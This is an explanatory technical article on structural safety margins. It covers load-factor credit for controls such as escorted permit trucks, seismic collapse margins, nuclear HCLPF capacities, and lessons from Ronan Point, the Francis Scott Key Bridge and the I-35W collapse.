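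The target was an average β of 2.5, with no case below 1.5. The data on ordinary traffic came from six interstate highways, where sensors in the road weigh trucks as they pass. The β calculations covered concrete and steel girder bridges with spans of 20 to 200 feet. In the following results, each bridge is just strong enough to pass the check with the stated factor.

| Situation | Load factor | Average β | Lowest β |
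|---|---|---|---|
| Permit truck alone | 1.10 | 3.56 | 2.56 |
| Another truck alongside | 1.10 | 2.25 | 0.56 |
| Another truck alongside | 1.40 | 3.00 | 1.54 |

If the engineer uses 1.10 and another truck is alongside after all, the average β drops from 3.56 to 2.25. The probability of failure rises from about 2 in 10,000 to about 120 in 10,000, an increase of about 66 times. In the worst case in the range, β is 0.56, which means a 29 percent chance that a girder reaches its limit state, though the bridge wouldn't necessarily collapse.

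The two cases are not fully comparable. For the truck in traffic, Sivakumar and Ghosn counted 100 crossings and assumed that another truck is alongside each time. They state no number of crossings for the truck alone, and an escorted permit covers a single trip. Over 100 crossings, the permit truck has 100 chances to be beside a very heavy truck, so a single lapse of the escort is probably less dangerous than a β of 2.25 suggests. A later study of heavy fire engines for the National Cooperative Highway Research Program, NCHRP (2019), explicitly assumes one crossing per day on a typical bridge and ten near a busy fire station. It does not rely on the bridge being otherwise empty, since nobody can clear the traffic before a fire engine arrives.

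Some of the margin in the escorted case is hidden in the standard formula that engineers usually use to estimate each girder's share of a truck. The formula overstates the bending load on an inner steel girder by 29 percent on average when one lane is loaded. A refined computer analysis removes this margin, and the average β for the truck alone is then 2.82, or a failure probability of about 1 in 400. If the truck also crosses at a crawl, Sivakumar and Ghosn let the engineer reduce the allowance for bounce to 5 percent, from the usual 33 percent reported by NCHRP. They also treat the weight of a special-permit truck as accurately known. The check can then depend on the escort having emptied the bridge, the driver going slowly, and the weight on the application being right.

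A tank of liquid is a simpler case. ASCE 7, the American load standard, applies the same load factor to a fluid with a well-defined pressure and maximum height as to the structure's own weight. That factor is 1.2 in combinations where the factor for people and goods is 1.6, and 1.4 when the fluid acts with the structure's weight alone. The smaller factor makes sense because a tank cannot hold liquid above its rim, whatever the operator does. But the rim doesn't limit density, and the denser liquid in the previous section's example would use up half of the 40 percent allowance.

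### When the control may fail

The first section worked out the risk of an escort that sometimes fails. In general,

P = (1 − q) · P_controlled + q · P_uncontrolled

where q is the chance that the control fails, and the other two terms are the failure probabilities with and without it. If losing control makes failure r times as likely, the overall risk doubles when

q = 1 / (r − 1)

In the truck case, r is about 66, so the risk doubles if another truck is alongside in 1 crossing out of 65, or 1.5 percent. In the concrete example, r is about 78, so the risk doubles if 1 building site in 77 has more scatter than promised. A larger credit raises r, so the control must be more reliable. If a control only halves the risk, r is 2, and losing the control completely only doubles the risk.

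For the bridge, q differs from the chance that the escort fails, because the other lane can be empty by luck. Siavashi and Eamon (2020), in *Load Truncation Approach for Development of Live Load Factors for Bridge Rating*, analysed about 89 million truck records from Michigan and found one case of several trucks on a bridge together for every 70 to 1,000 trucks alone, depending on the span. If a permit truck without an escort met another truck in 1 crossing out of 70, its risk would be about double that of a perfectly escorted truck. At 1 in 1,000, its risk would be about 7 percent higher. If every 15th truck had another next to it, as the original bridge code assumed, the risk would be about five times that of a perfectly escorted truck.

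This suggests that for a single trip the escort protects mainly against an unlikely event, and that a factor of 1.40 is very cautious. The factor is more reasonable for a permit that covers 100 trips, because at 1 in 70 per trip the chance of meeting at least one other truck is about 76 percent. The Michigan figures are for ordinary traffic at ordinary speeds. A slow permit truck spends longer on the bridge and other trucks will want to overtake it, so it is probably more likely to share the bridge with another truck.

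The formula also treats q as constant, although escorts can grow careless over time. It gives the risk for one member or one crossing, but lapses often affect several at once. If a contractor's quality system fails, all the columns may be weaker than the designer assumed, including those meant to take the load if one fails.

### What it costs to give no credit

A code could avoid these problems by ignoring controls and requiring the large margin everywhere. The column would then need the extra steel on every site, including well-run ones. The bridge check would use a factor of 1.40 even for an escorted truck, which would limit the truck to 79 percent of the weight it could otherwise have.

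Some loads cannot be split to meet a lower weight limit. *Load and Resistance Factor Rating (LRFR) in NYS* (Ghosn, Sivakumar and Miao, 2011) puts these "nondivisible" loads in a separate permit class. If the bridge fails the check, the haulier has to find another route or the state has to strengthen the bridge. Siavashi and Eamon point out that excessive caution is much more expensive for existing bridges than for new ones. A new bridge may only need slightly larger members, but an existing bridge may face an unnecessary weight limit, repair or replacement, and a weight limit can hurt the local economy.

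Consistency is another reason to allow smaller margins for controlled loads. Under the older rating method, Sivakumar and Ghosn found an average β of 2.94 for routine permit trucks, but only 1.35 for ordinary legal traffic on bridges rated right at their limit. They concluded that the old method might be "imposing unnecessary conservatism on truck permits". Their recalibration also lowered the target β for special-permit trucks in traffic from 3.5 to 2.5. It would be odd for a state to refuse a heavy truck on an empty bridge because of a risk it accepts every day from unsupervised traffic, though the same figures could equally be a reason to tighten the limits for ordinary traffic.

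I think the case for giving some credit is strong.

 Full credit is harder to defend, because it amounts to setting q to zero.

### Partial credit in process safety

Chemical plants and refineries rely on controls all the time, and their engineers have a method for giving partial credit, called layers of protection analysis. They start with how often something goes wrong and multiply by the chance that each protection fails when the plant needs it. Suppose a level controller fails once in ten years and would then overfill a tank. An operator who hears an alarm fails to act 1 time in 10, and an automatic shut-off fails 1 time in 100. The tank then overflows about once in 10,000 years:

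0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

The multiplication is valid only if the protections are independent. If the controller, the alarm and the shut-off all read the same level sensor, a fault in that sensor can disable all three. The alarm and the shut-off then do not count as protection against that fault.

Under IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries, designers can claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from a plant's ordinary control system, however well it seems to work. They can claim more for a dedicated safety system, but they have to support the claim with failure rates, and the plant's operators have to keep testing the system. For a valve with hidden faults, the average chance of failure on demand is roughly the fault rate times half the interval between tests, so engineers can calculate how much risk reduction is lost when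 testing lapses. A valve that develops such a fault once in 50 years has a 1 percent chance of failing on demand if the operator tests it every year, and about a 5 percent chance if the operator tests it every five years.

In the concrete example, the designer can likewise look for the factor that keeps the overall failure probability at 7 in 100,000 when control sometimes fails, instead of choosing between 1.36 for perfect control and 1.58 for none.

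| Chance that control fails (q) | Factor needed for β = 3.8 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.36 |
| 1 percent | 1.38 |
| 10 percent | 1.47 |
| 100 percent | 1.58 |

Allowing for lapses in control requires much extra strength only when the control is unreliable. If control fails on 1 site in 100, the designer needs only about 1.5 percent more strength than with perfect control. If it fails on 1 site in 10, the designer loses about half of the reduction in margin that perfect control would allow.

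If the escort gets only a tenfold credit, so that another truck is alongside the escorted truck in 1 crossing out of 10, the failure probability at the average β values is about 14 in 10,000. That corresponds to a β of 3.0, still above the target of 2.5. Even in the worst case in the table, β stays above the minimum of 1.5 until another truck is alongside in about 1 crossing out of 5. The factor of 1.10 is therefore enough even with a fairly unreliable escort, at least when the engineer uses the standard load-sharing formula, which contains a hidden margin. The margin is much smaller with a refined analysis at crawling speed.

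Sivakumar and Ghosn give no failure rate for escorts, so the tenfold credit is only a guess. In a process plant, IEC 61511 requires the operator to compare the failure rates assumed in the design with the actual rates in use. A state could do the same for escorts by recording how often another vehicle gets onto the bridge during an escorted crossing.

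## Requirements for events beyond the design level

A building that complies with its code can still be hit by an earthquake stronger than the one it was designed for, or by an explosion that the design calculation did not include. Engineers can describe a stronger earthquake as a multiple of the design earthquake and estimate the multiple at which the building would collapse. For explosions, vehicle impacts and causes that nobody has thought of, they usually assume instead that one wall or column is missing and work out what else would fall.

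### The collapse margin ratio

American engineers expect a strong earthquake to damage an ordinary building. They estimate the force on the building if it stayed elastic, then divide it by a factor R, which can be as high as 8. They can do this because a building that yields without breaking can survive with much less strength. According to the Applied Technology Council's *Quantification of Building Seismic Performance Factors*, R factors date from 1978 and were based largely on judgement. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted a way to test the R factors of new structural systems, and the Council completed one in 2009, usually called FEMA P-695.

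The method compares buildings against the maximum considered earthquake, the strongest shaking that the American load standard takes into account. A site experiences it roughly once in 2,500 years, and ordinary design uses two-thirds of it. Engineers model a range of buildings on a computer and scale up recorded earthquakes until half of the recordings make a model collapse. The collapse margin ratio is then

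CMR = shaking at which half the cases collapse / maximum considered shaking

Speicher, Dukes and Wong (2020), in *Collapse Risk of Steel Special Moment Frames per FEMA P695*, applied the method to six steel frames of 4, 8 and 16 storeys. They ran 44 recordings at each level of shaking. A run counted as a collapse if any storey leaned sideways by 7.5 percent of its height or the calculation failed to converge.

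If the collapse shaking is lognormal, the probability of collapse in the maximum considered earthquake is

P = Φ(−ln(CMR) / s)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and s is the scatter in the logarithm of the collapse shaking. The quantity ln(CMR)/s is therefore a reliability index for a building that experiences exactly this earthquake. The target is a collapse probability of at most 10 percent for a group of designs, and up to 20 percent is acceptable for a single building. With s = 0.5, a CMR of 1.9 just meets the 10 percent target. If s is really 0.7, the same CMR gives 18 percent, and the building would need a CMR of 2.45. Better test data and more detailed models reduce s, so a well-understood system can qualify with a smaller margin. But engineers set s largely by judgement. They also multiply the CMR by a correction for the frequencies in the recordings before comparing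 it with the target.

Ten percent is high next to the probabilities in earlier sections, but it applies only if the rare earthquake happens. Over all levels of shaking, weighted by how often they occur, the current American standard aims for a 1 percent chance of collapse in 50 years, according to Structure magazine's *Are Target Performance Objectives Consistent with Recent Damage Observations?*

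Speicher and colleagues found that their six frames generally met the intent of the code. Four of the six had earlier failed a check under ASCE 41, a standard that engineers use mostly for existing buildings, with criteria for a building's individual parts. Speicher and colleagues think ASCE 41 is too conservative.

Buildings close to active faults are less certain to meet the 10 percent target. FEMA's *Improving Performance of Buildings in Very High-Seismic Regions* (2024) analysed about 800 models of wood, steel and concrete buildings. The calculated collapse probability rose with the strength of the shaking and could exceed 10 percent, even though the code requires buildings to be stronger in proportion to the shaking. The main reason is that stronger shaking pushes a building further sideways, while the distance it can lean before collapsing stays about the same. For one type of steel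 frame, that limit is about 10 percent of a storey's height, whether the frame is designed for moderate or very strong shaking.

About 43 million people live in the regions concerned. FEMA recommends higher design strengths there because making buildings able to lean further would be harder. It adds that doing nothing would mean accepting a higher risk of collapse.

### A building shaken until it collapsed

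In September 2007, researchers in Japan put a full-scale four-storey steel building on a shake table and replayed a recording of the 1995 Kobe earthquake at increasing strength. Suita, Yamada and colleagues (2008), in *Collapse Experiment on 4-Story Steel Moment Frame*, reported these results for the three strongest runs:

| Strength of the recording | Multiple of the Japanese design level | Result |
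|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 1.0 | Slight yielding, storeys lean by up to about 1 percent |
| 60 percent | 1.5 | More yielding, storeys lean by up to about 2 percent |
| 100 percent | 2.5 | First storey collapses |

At 100 percent, the centre column began to lose strength 5.89 seconds into the recording. Until then, all four storeys had shared the movement, as the designers intended. Within 0.08 seconds the first storey was taking nearly all of it, and 0.6 seconds later the building came down onto its safety frame.

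The collapse point lies between 1.5 and 2.5 times the design level. Maison, Kasai and Deierlein (2009), in *ASCE-41 and FEMA-351 Evaluation of E-Defense Collapse Test*, estimated it with a computer model that had predicted the test results well. In the model, shaking at about 80 percent of the recording's strength, or about twice the design level, was just enough to cause collapse. This figure is not a collapse margin ratio, because calculating one would require many recordings.

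The designers had made the columns stronger than the parts they connect to, so that no single storey would give way first. Maison and colleagues give three reasons why one did anyway. The shaking bent the columns in two directions at once, while the design check considered each direction separately. The column walls also buckled. Finally, the steel in the beams was 32 percent stronger than its nominal value, so the beams stayed elastic and the columns took more of the damage. Extra strength in one part of a building can therefore make another part fail first.

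A test that a building survives gives less information about where its margin ends. In 2025, researchers at UC San Diego shook a ten-storey building of cold-formed steel, a light material that American codes limit to about six storeys in earthquake regions. *Full-Scale 10-Story Cold-Formed Steel Building Shake Table Test* (Zhang, Sorosh and colleagues, 2026) describes 18 runs, the last of which reached an estimated 109 percent of the maximum considered shaking. The load-bearing structure kept its integrity, according to UC San Diego's *Breaking the Six-Story Barrier*. Johnson's *Advancing Cold-Formed Steel in Mid-Rise Buildings*, written for a steel-industry website, reports that the storeys leaned by at most about 1.2 percent and that assessors estimated repairs at less than $150,000. This is good evidence that the design withstands shaking at about the maximum considered level, but it does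 not show whether the building would have collapsed at 1.3 times that level or at 3 times.

### Nuclear plants and cliff edges

Nuclear engineers use a more cautious measure than the shaking at which half the cases fail. They look for the shaking at which they can be 95 percent confident that the probability of failure is below 5 percent. They call this the HCLPF capacity, for "high confidence of low probability of failure". If capacities are lognormal, it is

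C = A · exp(−1.645 · (s_R + s_U))

where A is the median capacity, s_R is the scatter from one earthquake to the next, and s_U is the uncertainty about the median itself. The number 1.645 appears because 5 percent of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below its average.

Under guidance from 2010, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects designers of new reactors to show an HCLPF capacity of about 1.67 times the design earthquake for every sequence of failures that leads to core damage or a failed containment. If the design earthquake has a peak acceleration of 0.3 g, or 30 percent of gravity, the HCLPF capacity must be 0.5 g. With illustrative values of 0.25 for s_R and 0.35 for s_U, the median capacity must be 1.34 g, about 4.5 times the design earthquake. The best single estimate of the failure probability at 0.5 g is then about 1 percent.

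European utilities ask for a plant that withstands 1.4 times its design earthquake. EDF Energy used 1.6 when it assessed the UK version of the EPR reactor, which raised the target from 0.35 g to 0.4 g. A higher multiple doesn't always mean a safer plant, because it may be applied to a smaller design earthquake. The design earthquake can also be out of date. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had operators compare new estimates of the shaking at their sites with the earthquakes their plants were built for.

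Events beyond the design level matter because they account for much of the risk. For nuclear plants in the eastern United States, earthquakes about two to four times the design level have dominated the calculated frequency of core melt.

Engineers can use a simple rule to estimate a whole plant's HCLPF capacity from the capacities of its components. The lowest capacity applies if any one of several failures is enough to cause an accident, and the highest applies if all of them have to happen together. Suppose a plant loses its cooling if its water tank fails, or if both of its emergency generators fail. The tank has a capacity of 0.45 g, and the generators have capacities of 0.55 g and 0.60 g. The pair of generators then has a capacity of 0.60 g and the whole system has a capacity of 0.45 g, so money for improvements should go into the tank. The rule overstates the generators' combined capacity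 if they have a common weakness, such as identical anchor bolts in the same floor.

An HCLPF capacity of 0.5 g does not show whether there is a cliff edge at 0.55 g, meaning a point where a small excess causes a large loss. For example, a flood 10 cm below the top of a flood wall does no harm, but one 20 cm higher may reach every pump and generator behind the wall. Engineers find cliff edges by raising the earthquake or flood step by step in their calculations and recording which safety functions the plant loses at each step. European regulators had operators do this after Fukushima, in what they called stress tests.

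A higher wall raises the flood level at which the plant suddenly loses all power. Placing one generator on higher ground leaves the plant with some power in the same flood. Moving the generator is often better when nobody can confidently estimate the largest possible flood.

The search finds cliff edges only in the chains of events that engineers include. In the first stage of its earthquake assessment, EDF Energy did not analyse in detail the fires and floods that an earthquake might start inside the plant. A pipe that breaks at 0.4 g and floods a switchgear room could be a cliff edge even if the switchgear can withstand 0.6 g.

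### Ronan Point

Early on 16 May 1968, a tenant on the 18th floor of Ronan Point, a new 22-storey block of flats in London, lit a match for the stove, and leaking gas exploded. The Concrete Centre's *Ronan Point remembered* (2018) reports four deaths and 17 injuries, while Inside Housing's *The LPS files* reports five deaths.

The builders had built the block from large concrete panels, with no separate frame. The explosion blew out panels of a load-bearing outer wall, and the whole south-east corner of the block collapsed, above and below the flat. The public inquiry called this "progressive collapse". The housing minister told Parliament that the inquiry blamed the design rather than the workmanship (Hansard, 1968). The local authority had certified that the block complied with the by-laws, and the minister acknowledged that designers, government departments and professional bodies had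 all failed to recognise the danger.

The inquiry recommended steel ties at the joints and layouts that let loads take another route if a part fails. English building regulations, as quoted by the reference site Designing Buildings, now require that an accident not cause collapse "to an extent disproportionate to the cause". For taller blocks, designers have three main ways to comply.

The designer connects floors, walls and columns with continuous steel ties, so that a floor that loses a support can hang from its neighbours. In the Eurocode rule for framed buildings, an internal tie must resist a force of 0.8 · (g + ψq) · s · L, or 75 kN if that is more. Here g is the floor's own weight per square metre, ψq is the share of the load from people and furniture that is likely to be present, s is the spacing of the ties and L is their span. The formula has no term for an explosion. With a combined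 load of 6.25 kN per square metre, a spacing of 6 metres and a span of 7 metres, the force is 210 kN.

In notional removal, the designer takes out one column or one length of wall at a time in the calculation and checks how much of the building would collapse. The usual limit is 15 percent of the floor area or 100 square metres, whichever is smaller, on each of two adjacent storeys. The partial factors on the loads are about 1 in this check, since the damaged building only has to stand long enough for people to get out.

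If removing a member would bring down too much of the structure, the designer treats it as a key element and makes it strong enough to withstand a pressure of 34 kPa. That is about 3.5 tonnes on every square metre, or roughly 20 times the load from people and furniture that designers assume for a flat.

These rules avoid a problem that would defeat the methods for earthquakes: nobody has a good estimate of how often a gas explosion, a lorry or an unknown cause will destroy a particular column. The probability of a disproportionate collapse is the product

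P(event) × P(member lost, given the event) × P(wide collapse, given the lost member)

Ties and alternative routes for the load reduce the last term. If they reduce it from 50 percent to 5 percent, the overall risk falls tenfold whatever the first two terms are, so the designer doesn't need to know them.

The people who write the rules still have to decide whether that tenfold reduction is worth its cost, which depends on the first two terms. They mostly get around this by making the rules stricter for buildings where a collapse would kill more people. They also assume a certain size of damage, because a building that can survive losing any one column may not survive losing two neighbouring ones. The key-element rule is closest to an ordinary design load, since a large enough explosion can exceed 34 kPa.

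### Four strategies and where they fail

Extra strength helps most against larger versions of loads the designer planned for, such as deeper snow or a heavier truck. It helps less when the load arrives in an unexpected way. A thicker floor slab at Ronan Point would not have held up the corner once the wall was gone, and might have made things worse by adding weight. The Kobe test and FEMA's calculations also show that strength in the wrong member can shift the failure elsewhere, and that added strength doesn't necessarily let a building lean further before it collapses.

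Gradual failure gives people time to act if the load grows slowly and someone is looking. An owner may see a steel beam sag under accumulating snow hours or days before it breaks. Yielding also absorbs energy, which helps in an earthquake even though there is no time to leave. After the 60 percent run in Japan, an inspector could have seen that a column had begun to bulge near its base. In a real earthquake at full strength, the building would have gone from undamaged to collapsed in a few seconds. Plasterboard can also conceal damage, and most buildings don't have accelerometers on every floor to help detect it. Zhang, Sorosh and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Modal Characteristics and Model Comparison*, used such instruments in the San Diego building and found that its natural vibrations became slower as damage accumulated.

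Alternative load paths protect against local damage from almost any cause, including causes that nobody foresaw. They fail if the damage is too large or if the same defect affects every path, for example because a contractor left the steel out of every joint.

Ties can also spread a collapse. When a floor loses one column, the ties let it sag like a hammock and pass its weight to the columns around it. But if it loses several, the floor may fall while the ties still hold, pulling down neighbouring columns that would otherwise have stood. The tying rules don't protect against this because they set a minimum strength but no maximum.

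One answer is to make connections that hold when the damage is small but break along chosen lines when it is large. These connections must be stronger than the pull of a sagging floor and weaker than the columns they pull on. The ENDURE research project tested a full-scale steel building by suddenly removing three columns. B-Resilient's *ENDURE Project Achieves Major Milestone with Full-Scale Partial Collapse Test* reports that part of the building collapsed and a substantial part remained standing. The result shows that a collapse can stop partway through a real building. Only a comparison with a more strongly connected building would show how much the breaking connections contributed.

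Limiting use is the quickest measure because it needs no construction work. In August 1968, three months after the explosion, the British government advised local authorities to cut off the gas in blocks that might be at risk, then thought to number about 50. The inquiry recommended keeping the gas off in vulnerable blocks until their owners had strengthened them. A regulator can similarly narrow a driverless car's permit after an accident.

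A limit on use prevents only the causes of failure it covers. Strong wind or a fire could also have started a progressive collapse at Ronan Point, according to a case study from UNC Charlotte. The designers had followed a 1952 code and allowed for winds of 63 mph, although winds of 105 mph were likely at that height about once in 60 years. Wind pressure grows with the square of the speed, so a 105 mph wind would have pushed on the walls almost three times as hard as the design assumed. By November 1968 the government had widened its review to fire and wind, and the minister expected to appraise as many as 200 blocks.

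A limit on use is also a controlled condition that someone has to maintain for as long as the weakness remains. Inside Housing reports an estimate that about 350 large-panel buildings in England and 59 in Scotland still have mains gas. The inquiry's recommendations allow this if the owners have dealt with the weak joints, so the buildings' safety depends partly on whether the owners still have reliable records of work that may be more than 50 years old.

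## What failure investigations found

Random scatter in loads and materials, which is what the reliability index β mainly covers, explains few of the failures that investigators have studied. A. C. Walker (1981), in *Study and Analysis of the First 120 Failure Cases*, sorted failures in buildings by their main cause:

| Main cause | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Poor understanding of the loads or of how the structure behaves | 43 percent |
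| Mistakes in erecting the structure | 13 percent |
| Random variation in loads, materials and workmanship | 10 percent |
| Departures from the contract | 9 percent |
| Mistakes in drawings or calculations | 7 percent |
| Misuse, sabotage, catastrophe or deterioration | 7 percent |
| Missing information in contracts or instructions | 4 percent |
| Other | 7 percent |

Errors of some kind make up about three quarters of these cases. The invented office building in an earlier section had ten failures from gross error for every one that the calculation allowed for, so that ratio was fairly close.

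Matousek and Schneider (1976), two engineers in Zurich, also blamed human error for most of the 800 cases of damage they reviewed. They judged that the next person to handle the documents could have caught about a third of the errors by reading carefully, and that extra checks could have caught more than half. These estimates are probably optimistic, since a real checker would not have known where to look.

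Wardhana and Hadipriono (2003), in *Analysis of Recent Bridge Failures in the United States*, studied 503 failures between 1989 and 2000. Floods and scour (the washing away of soil from around a foundation) caused about 53 percent, collisions about 12 percent, and overload about 9 percent. Design and construction errors caused only a few percent.

Much of the difference comes from how people classify the cases. If a flood undermines a bridge whose designer never considered scour, one survey will list the cause as flooding and another as a poor understanding of the loads. The surveys therefore give no reliable figure for the share of failures caused by hazards left out of the design. These hazards could account for most of the 53 percent for bridges and a large part of the 43 percent for buildings.

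None of these collections is a random sample. Wardhana and Hadipriono relied on records that state highway departments reported, and the 1993 Mississippi floods happened during the period they studied. Insurers and courts pay for investigations when somebody may be liable, which makes errors more likely to be found. A farm bridge that breaks under a grain truck may get a new deck without any report. The surveys also do not count the structures that have similar errors but are still standing, so they cannot show how dangerous a given error is.

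### The Francis Scott Key Bridge

The Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore opened in 1977 and collapsed on 26 March 2024, when the container ship *Dali* hit one of its piers. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) covered the collapse in an interim report, *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025), and a final report, *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025).

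The designers followed a 1969 code that did not mention ship collisions, but they protected the two main piers anyway. Each pier had a fender of crushable concrete and timber. Four dolphins, free-standing structures that stop or deflect a ship, stood in the water nearby, each 28 feet in diameter.

This protection worked in 1980, when the *Blue Nagoya*, a 390-foot container ship, lost its steering about 600 yards from the bridge and ran into Pier 17. The collision destroyed the fender, but the ship stopped and the pier suffered only minor surface damage. Repair crews then rebuilt the fender to its original design.

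Ships kept growing after the bridge opened, when the largest container ships were about 700 feet long. The *Dali* was 984 feet long and displaced more than 112,000 metric tons, about ten times as much as the *Blue Nagoya*. At the same speed, it would hit a pier with about ten times the energy. The total weight of cargo through the port also rose by 72 percent between 2013 and 2023.

Inspectors examined the bridge in March 2021 and May 2023. They rated its structure as satisfactory and found the pier protection in place and functioning properly. Nothing suggests that they were careless. Such inspections look for deterioration and changes since the last visit, and a fender can be in perfect condition but far too weak for the ships that now pass it.

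On the night of the accident, a loose signal wire cut the *Dali*'s low-voltage power at about 1:25 a.m. The steering pumps stopped, and the main engine shut down automatically because its cooling pump had lost power. The crew restored power within 58 seconds. But two of the ship's generators were drawing fuel from a flushing pump, which was meant for cleaning pipes and did not restart automatically. The generators ran short of fuel, and the ship lost power again. At about 1:29 it hit Pier 17 without touching any of the dolphins.

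Relying on the flushing pump is a separate example of an eroded assumption. The ship's builder had given the generators supply pumps with a backup and an automatic restart, but crews on this ship and at least one other had got used to running the generators without them.

Police stopped traffic after a warning from the ship's pilot, and the last vehicles left the bridge about 48 seconds before the impact, according to the NTSB. Nobody warned the road crew working on the bridge, and six of them died.

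### The annual frequency of collapse

A method for estimating this risk had existed since 1991. After a ship brought down the Sunshine Skyway Bridge in Florida in 1980, killing 35 people, the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) published a guide to designing bridges for ship collisions. Its main formula gives the annual frequency of collapse:

AF = N · PA · PG · PC · PF

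- N is the number of ships of a given type, size and loading that pass each year and could hit the pier. In 2023, large ships made 3,775 passages between the Key Bridge's two main piers.
- PA is the probability that a ship goes off course. AASHTO starts from 0.6 in 10,000 passages for ships, and engineers raise this for bends, currents and dense traffic.
- PG is the probability that a ship that has gone off course hits the pier. The method assumes that the ship's sideways position follows a bell curve whose standard deviation is the ship's length. For a ship of the *Dali*'s length and width, and a pier 550 feet from the middle of the channel, this gives about 5 percent, before allowing for the width of the pier.
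- PC is the probability that the bridge collapses if a ship hits the pier. It depends on the pier's strength divided by the force of the impact.
- PF is a correction for land or structures that block the ship's path. It is 1 for an unprotected pier and 0 for a fully protected one.

Engineers calculate this product for each pier, each class of ship and each direction of travel, then add up the results.

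Larger ships have the sharpest effect on PC, the chance of collapse in a collision. If a pier can resist a fifth of the impact force, the method gives a 9 percent chance of collapse. A ship with ten times the carrying capacity hits about 3.2 times as hard at the same speed, because the force in AASHTO's formula grows with the square root of capacity. The chance of collapse then rises to 43 percent, almost five times as high, even though the pier hasn't changed.

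After the Key Bridge collapsed, the NTSB used recent ship traffic to calculate how often ship strikes would be expected to bring it down. The result was 0.0029 collapses per year, or about one in 340 years, with the two main piers accounting for 98 percent of the total. AASHTO's threshold for bridges that are important links in the national defence road network, as this one was, is 0.0001 per year, or one in 10,000 years.

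Spread over the ship passages in 2023, the risk comes to about 1 in 1.3 million per passage. Even if the bridge had faced the recent traffic for all of its 47 years, it would have had an 87 percent chance of surviving. Its long survival was therefore weak evidence that it met the threshold.

To meet the threshold with the same traffic, the Key Bridge's owner would have needed protection that prevented about 97 percent of the expected collapses. For comparison, the owner of the Delaware Memorial Bridge commissioned studies in 2019, after earlier accidents there, and chose eight new dolphins, each 80 feet in diameter, for about $90 million to $100 million. NTSB warns that costs at one bridge do not apply directly to another. Replacing the Key Bridge will cost an estimated $4.3 billion to $5.2 billion. At a collapse frequency of 0.0029 a year, the expected loss from rebuilding alone was at least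 $12 million a year, so similar dolphins could have recovered their cost in about eight years if they had removed nearly all of the risk.

The calculation does not show how much of the risk came from the growth of ships. The 1969 code left out ship collisions, and the bridge might have exceeded the threshold when it opened, if one had existed then. The case probably involves both a hazard that the code omitted and an assumption about ship size that later became false.

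### Who could require the calculation

The Federal Highway Administration has required new bridges on the national network to meet these collision rules since 1994. For existing bridges, the law lets it require owners to assess only how much traffic load the bridge can carry. AASHTO recommended in 1991, and again in 2009, that owners also assess older bridges for collision risk, but it cannot require this.

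The Maryland Transportation Authority owned the bridge and could have done the calculation at any time, but it never did, and no rule required it to. It almost certainly knew about the method, because it belonged to an AASHTO subcommittee for the bridge design code, which refers to the guide. Another Maryland agency was on the committee that developed the guide's 2009 edition.

People in Baltimore had also discussed the danger. At a meeting of the port's harbour safety committee in March 2006, a state transportation official said the 1991 guide did not apply to the area's bridges because they were all older. The harbour pilots spoke about the importance of protecting bridges, and the owner's representative then said the Key Bridge was not designed to withstand a collision with a large ship. Pier protection stayed on the committee's action list for years, but the committee had no enforcement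 power, and NTSB found that the discussions of larger ships led to no outcome.

The bridge's owner maintains that the collapse was "the sole fault of the DALI" and resulted from the gross negligence of the ship's owners and operators, as quoted in *Vulnerability Assessments Needed on 68 Bridges in 19 States*, an article from the road builders' association ARTBA. The NTSB agrees that the ship's loss of power caused the collision, but it lists the bridge's lack of protection as a contributing cause of the collapse and the deaths.

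Its best argument for doing so comes from Coast Guard records of 328 bridge strikes by large ocean-going ships between 2002 and 2023. Only 15 cited a loss of power or propulsion, and three cited a steering problem. Others cited wind, currents, misjudged clearances or poor manoeuvring, and about a quarter gave no known cause. More reliable engines would therefore prevent only a small share of strikes. A stronger or better protected pier helps no matter what sent the ship off course, just as steel ties helped against causes of collapse other than gas explosions like the one at Ronan Point.

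### The other 68 bridges

The NTSB then looked for other bridges in the same position, selecting those built before 1996 that had piers in the water, at least 80 feet of clearance, and about 100 or more passages by ocean-going ships a year. It found 68 that had no assessment based on recent traffic, belonging to 30 owners in 19 states. In March 2025, it urged the owners to do the calculation and, if the result was over the threshold, to plan how to reduce the risk.

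By 25 November 2025, a week after the final report, owners had reported 14 bridges over the threshold and 22 under it, and were still working on the other 32. These figures come from NTSB's online summary of the owners' replies, and NTSB did not check the owners' calculations. The 14 include both spans of the Chesapeake Bay Bridge. The Maryland Transportation Authority, which owns both that bridge and the Key Bridge, is refining the analysis and plans to design possible physical protection.

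Some old bridges easily met the risk threshold. New York's MTA Bridges and Tunnels (2025) calculated an annual collapse frequency of 0.0000048 for the Verrazzano-Narrows Bridge, or less than one collapse in 200,000 years. Michigan's Mackinac Bridge also came in below the threshold in July 2026, according to The Mining Journal's *Report confirms Mackinac Bridge below threshold risk of collapse* (2026).

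The Coast Guard, which oversees ship traffic, must under its own rules review each critical waterway at least every five years. A Coast Guard inquiry after the Baltimore collapse found that 18 of 41 port zones had no record of completing a review since 2015 (Schuler, 2026, *Coast Guard Key Bridge Inquiry Finds U.S. Ports Facing Growing Risks*). The programme responsible was short of an estimated 31 percent of its staff. A legal duty to check would have helped in Baltimore, but these figures suggest that such a duty can go unmet when there are too few staff to carry it out.

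Ships continue to hit bridges. In November 2026, a bulk carrier struck the Tacony-Palmyra Bridge on the Delaware River and left its movable span temporarily unable to close (Schuler, 2026, *Singapore-Flagged Bulk Carrier Strikes Delaware River Bridge, Coast Guard Investigating*).

### The I-35W bridge

The I-35W highway bridge in Minneapolis fell into the Mississippi on 1 August 2007, killing 13 people and injuring 145. Steel sheets called gusset plates joined the members of its truss. The National Transportation Safety Board found in its 2008 report that the plates at some of the most heavily loaded joints were half an inch thick, about half of what the design required. The design firm made the mistake in the 1960s, and neither its own checkers nor the state's caught it.

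The bridge stood for 40 years despite this mistake because other parts of its design provided a hidden safety margin. The state added two inches of concrete to the deck in 1977 and heavier barriers in 1998, which increased the bridge's own weight by roughly 20 percent. On the day of the collapse, contractors resurfacing the road had also placed almost 290 US tons of vehicles, sand, and gravel near the weak joints.

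Engineers had calculated the bridge's safe load several times but left out the gusset plates. This was normal practice nationwide, because engineers assumed that a connection was stronger than the members it joined. The assumption was well known and usually true, but it had been false for this bridge since 1967, and each addition of weight reduced whatever margin the plates had.

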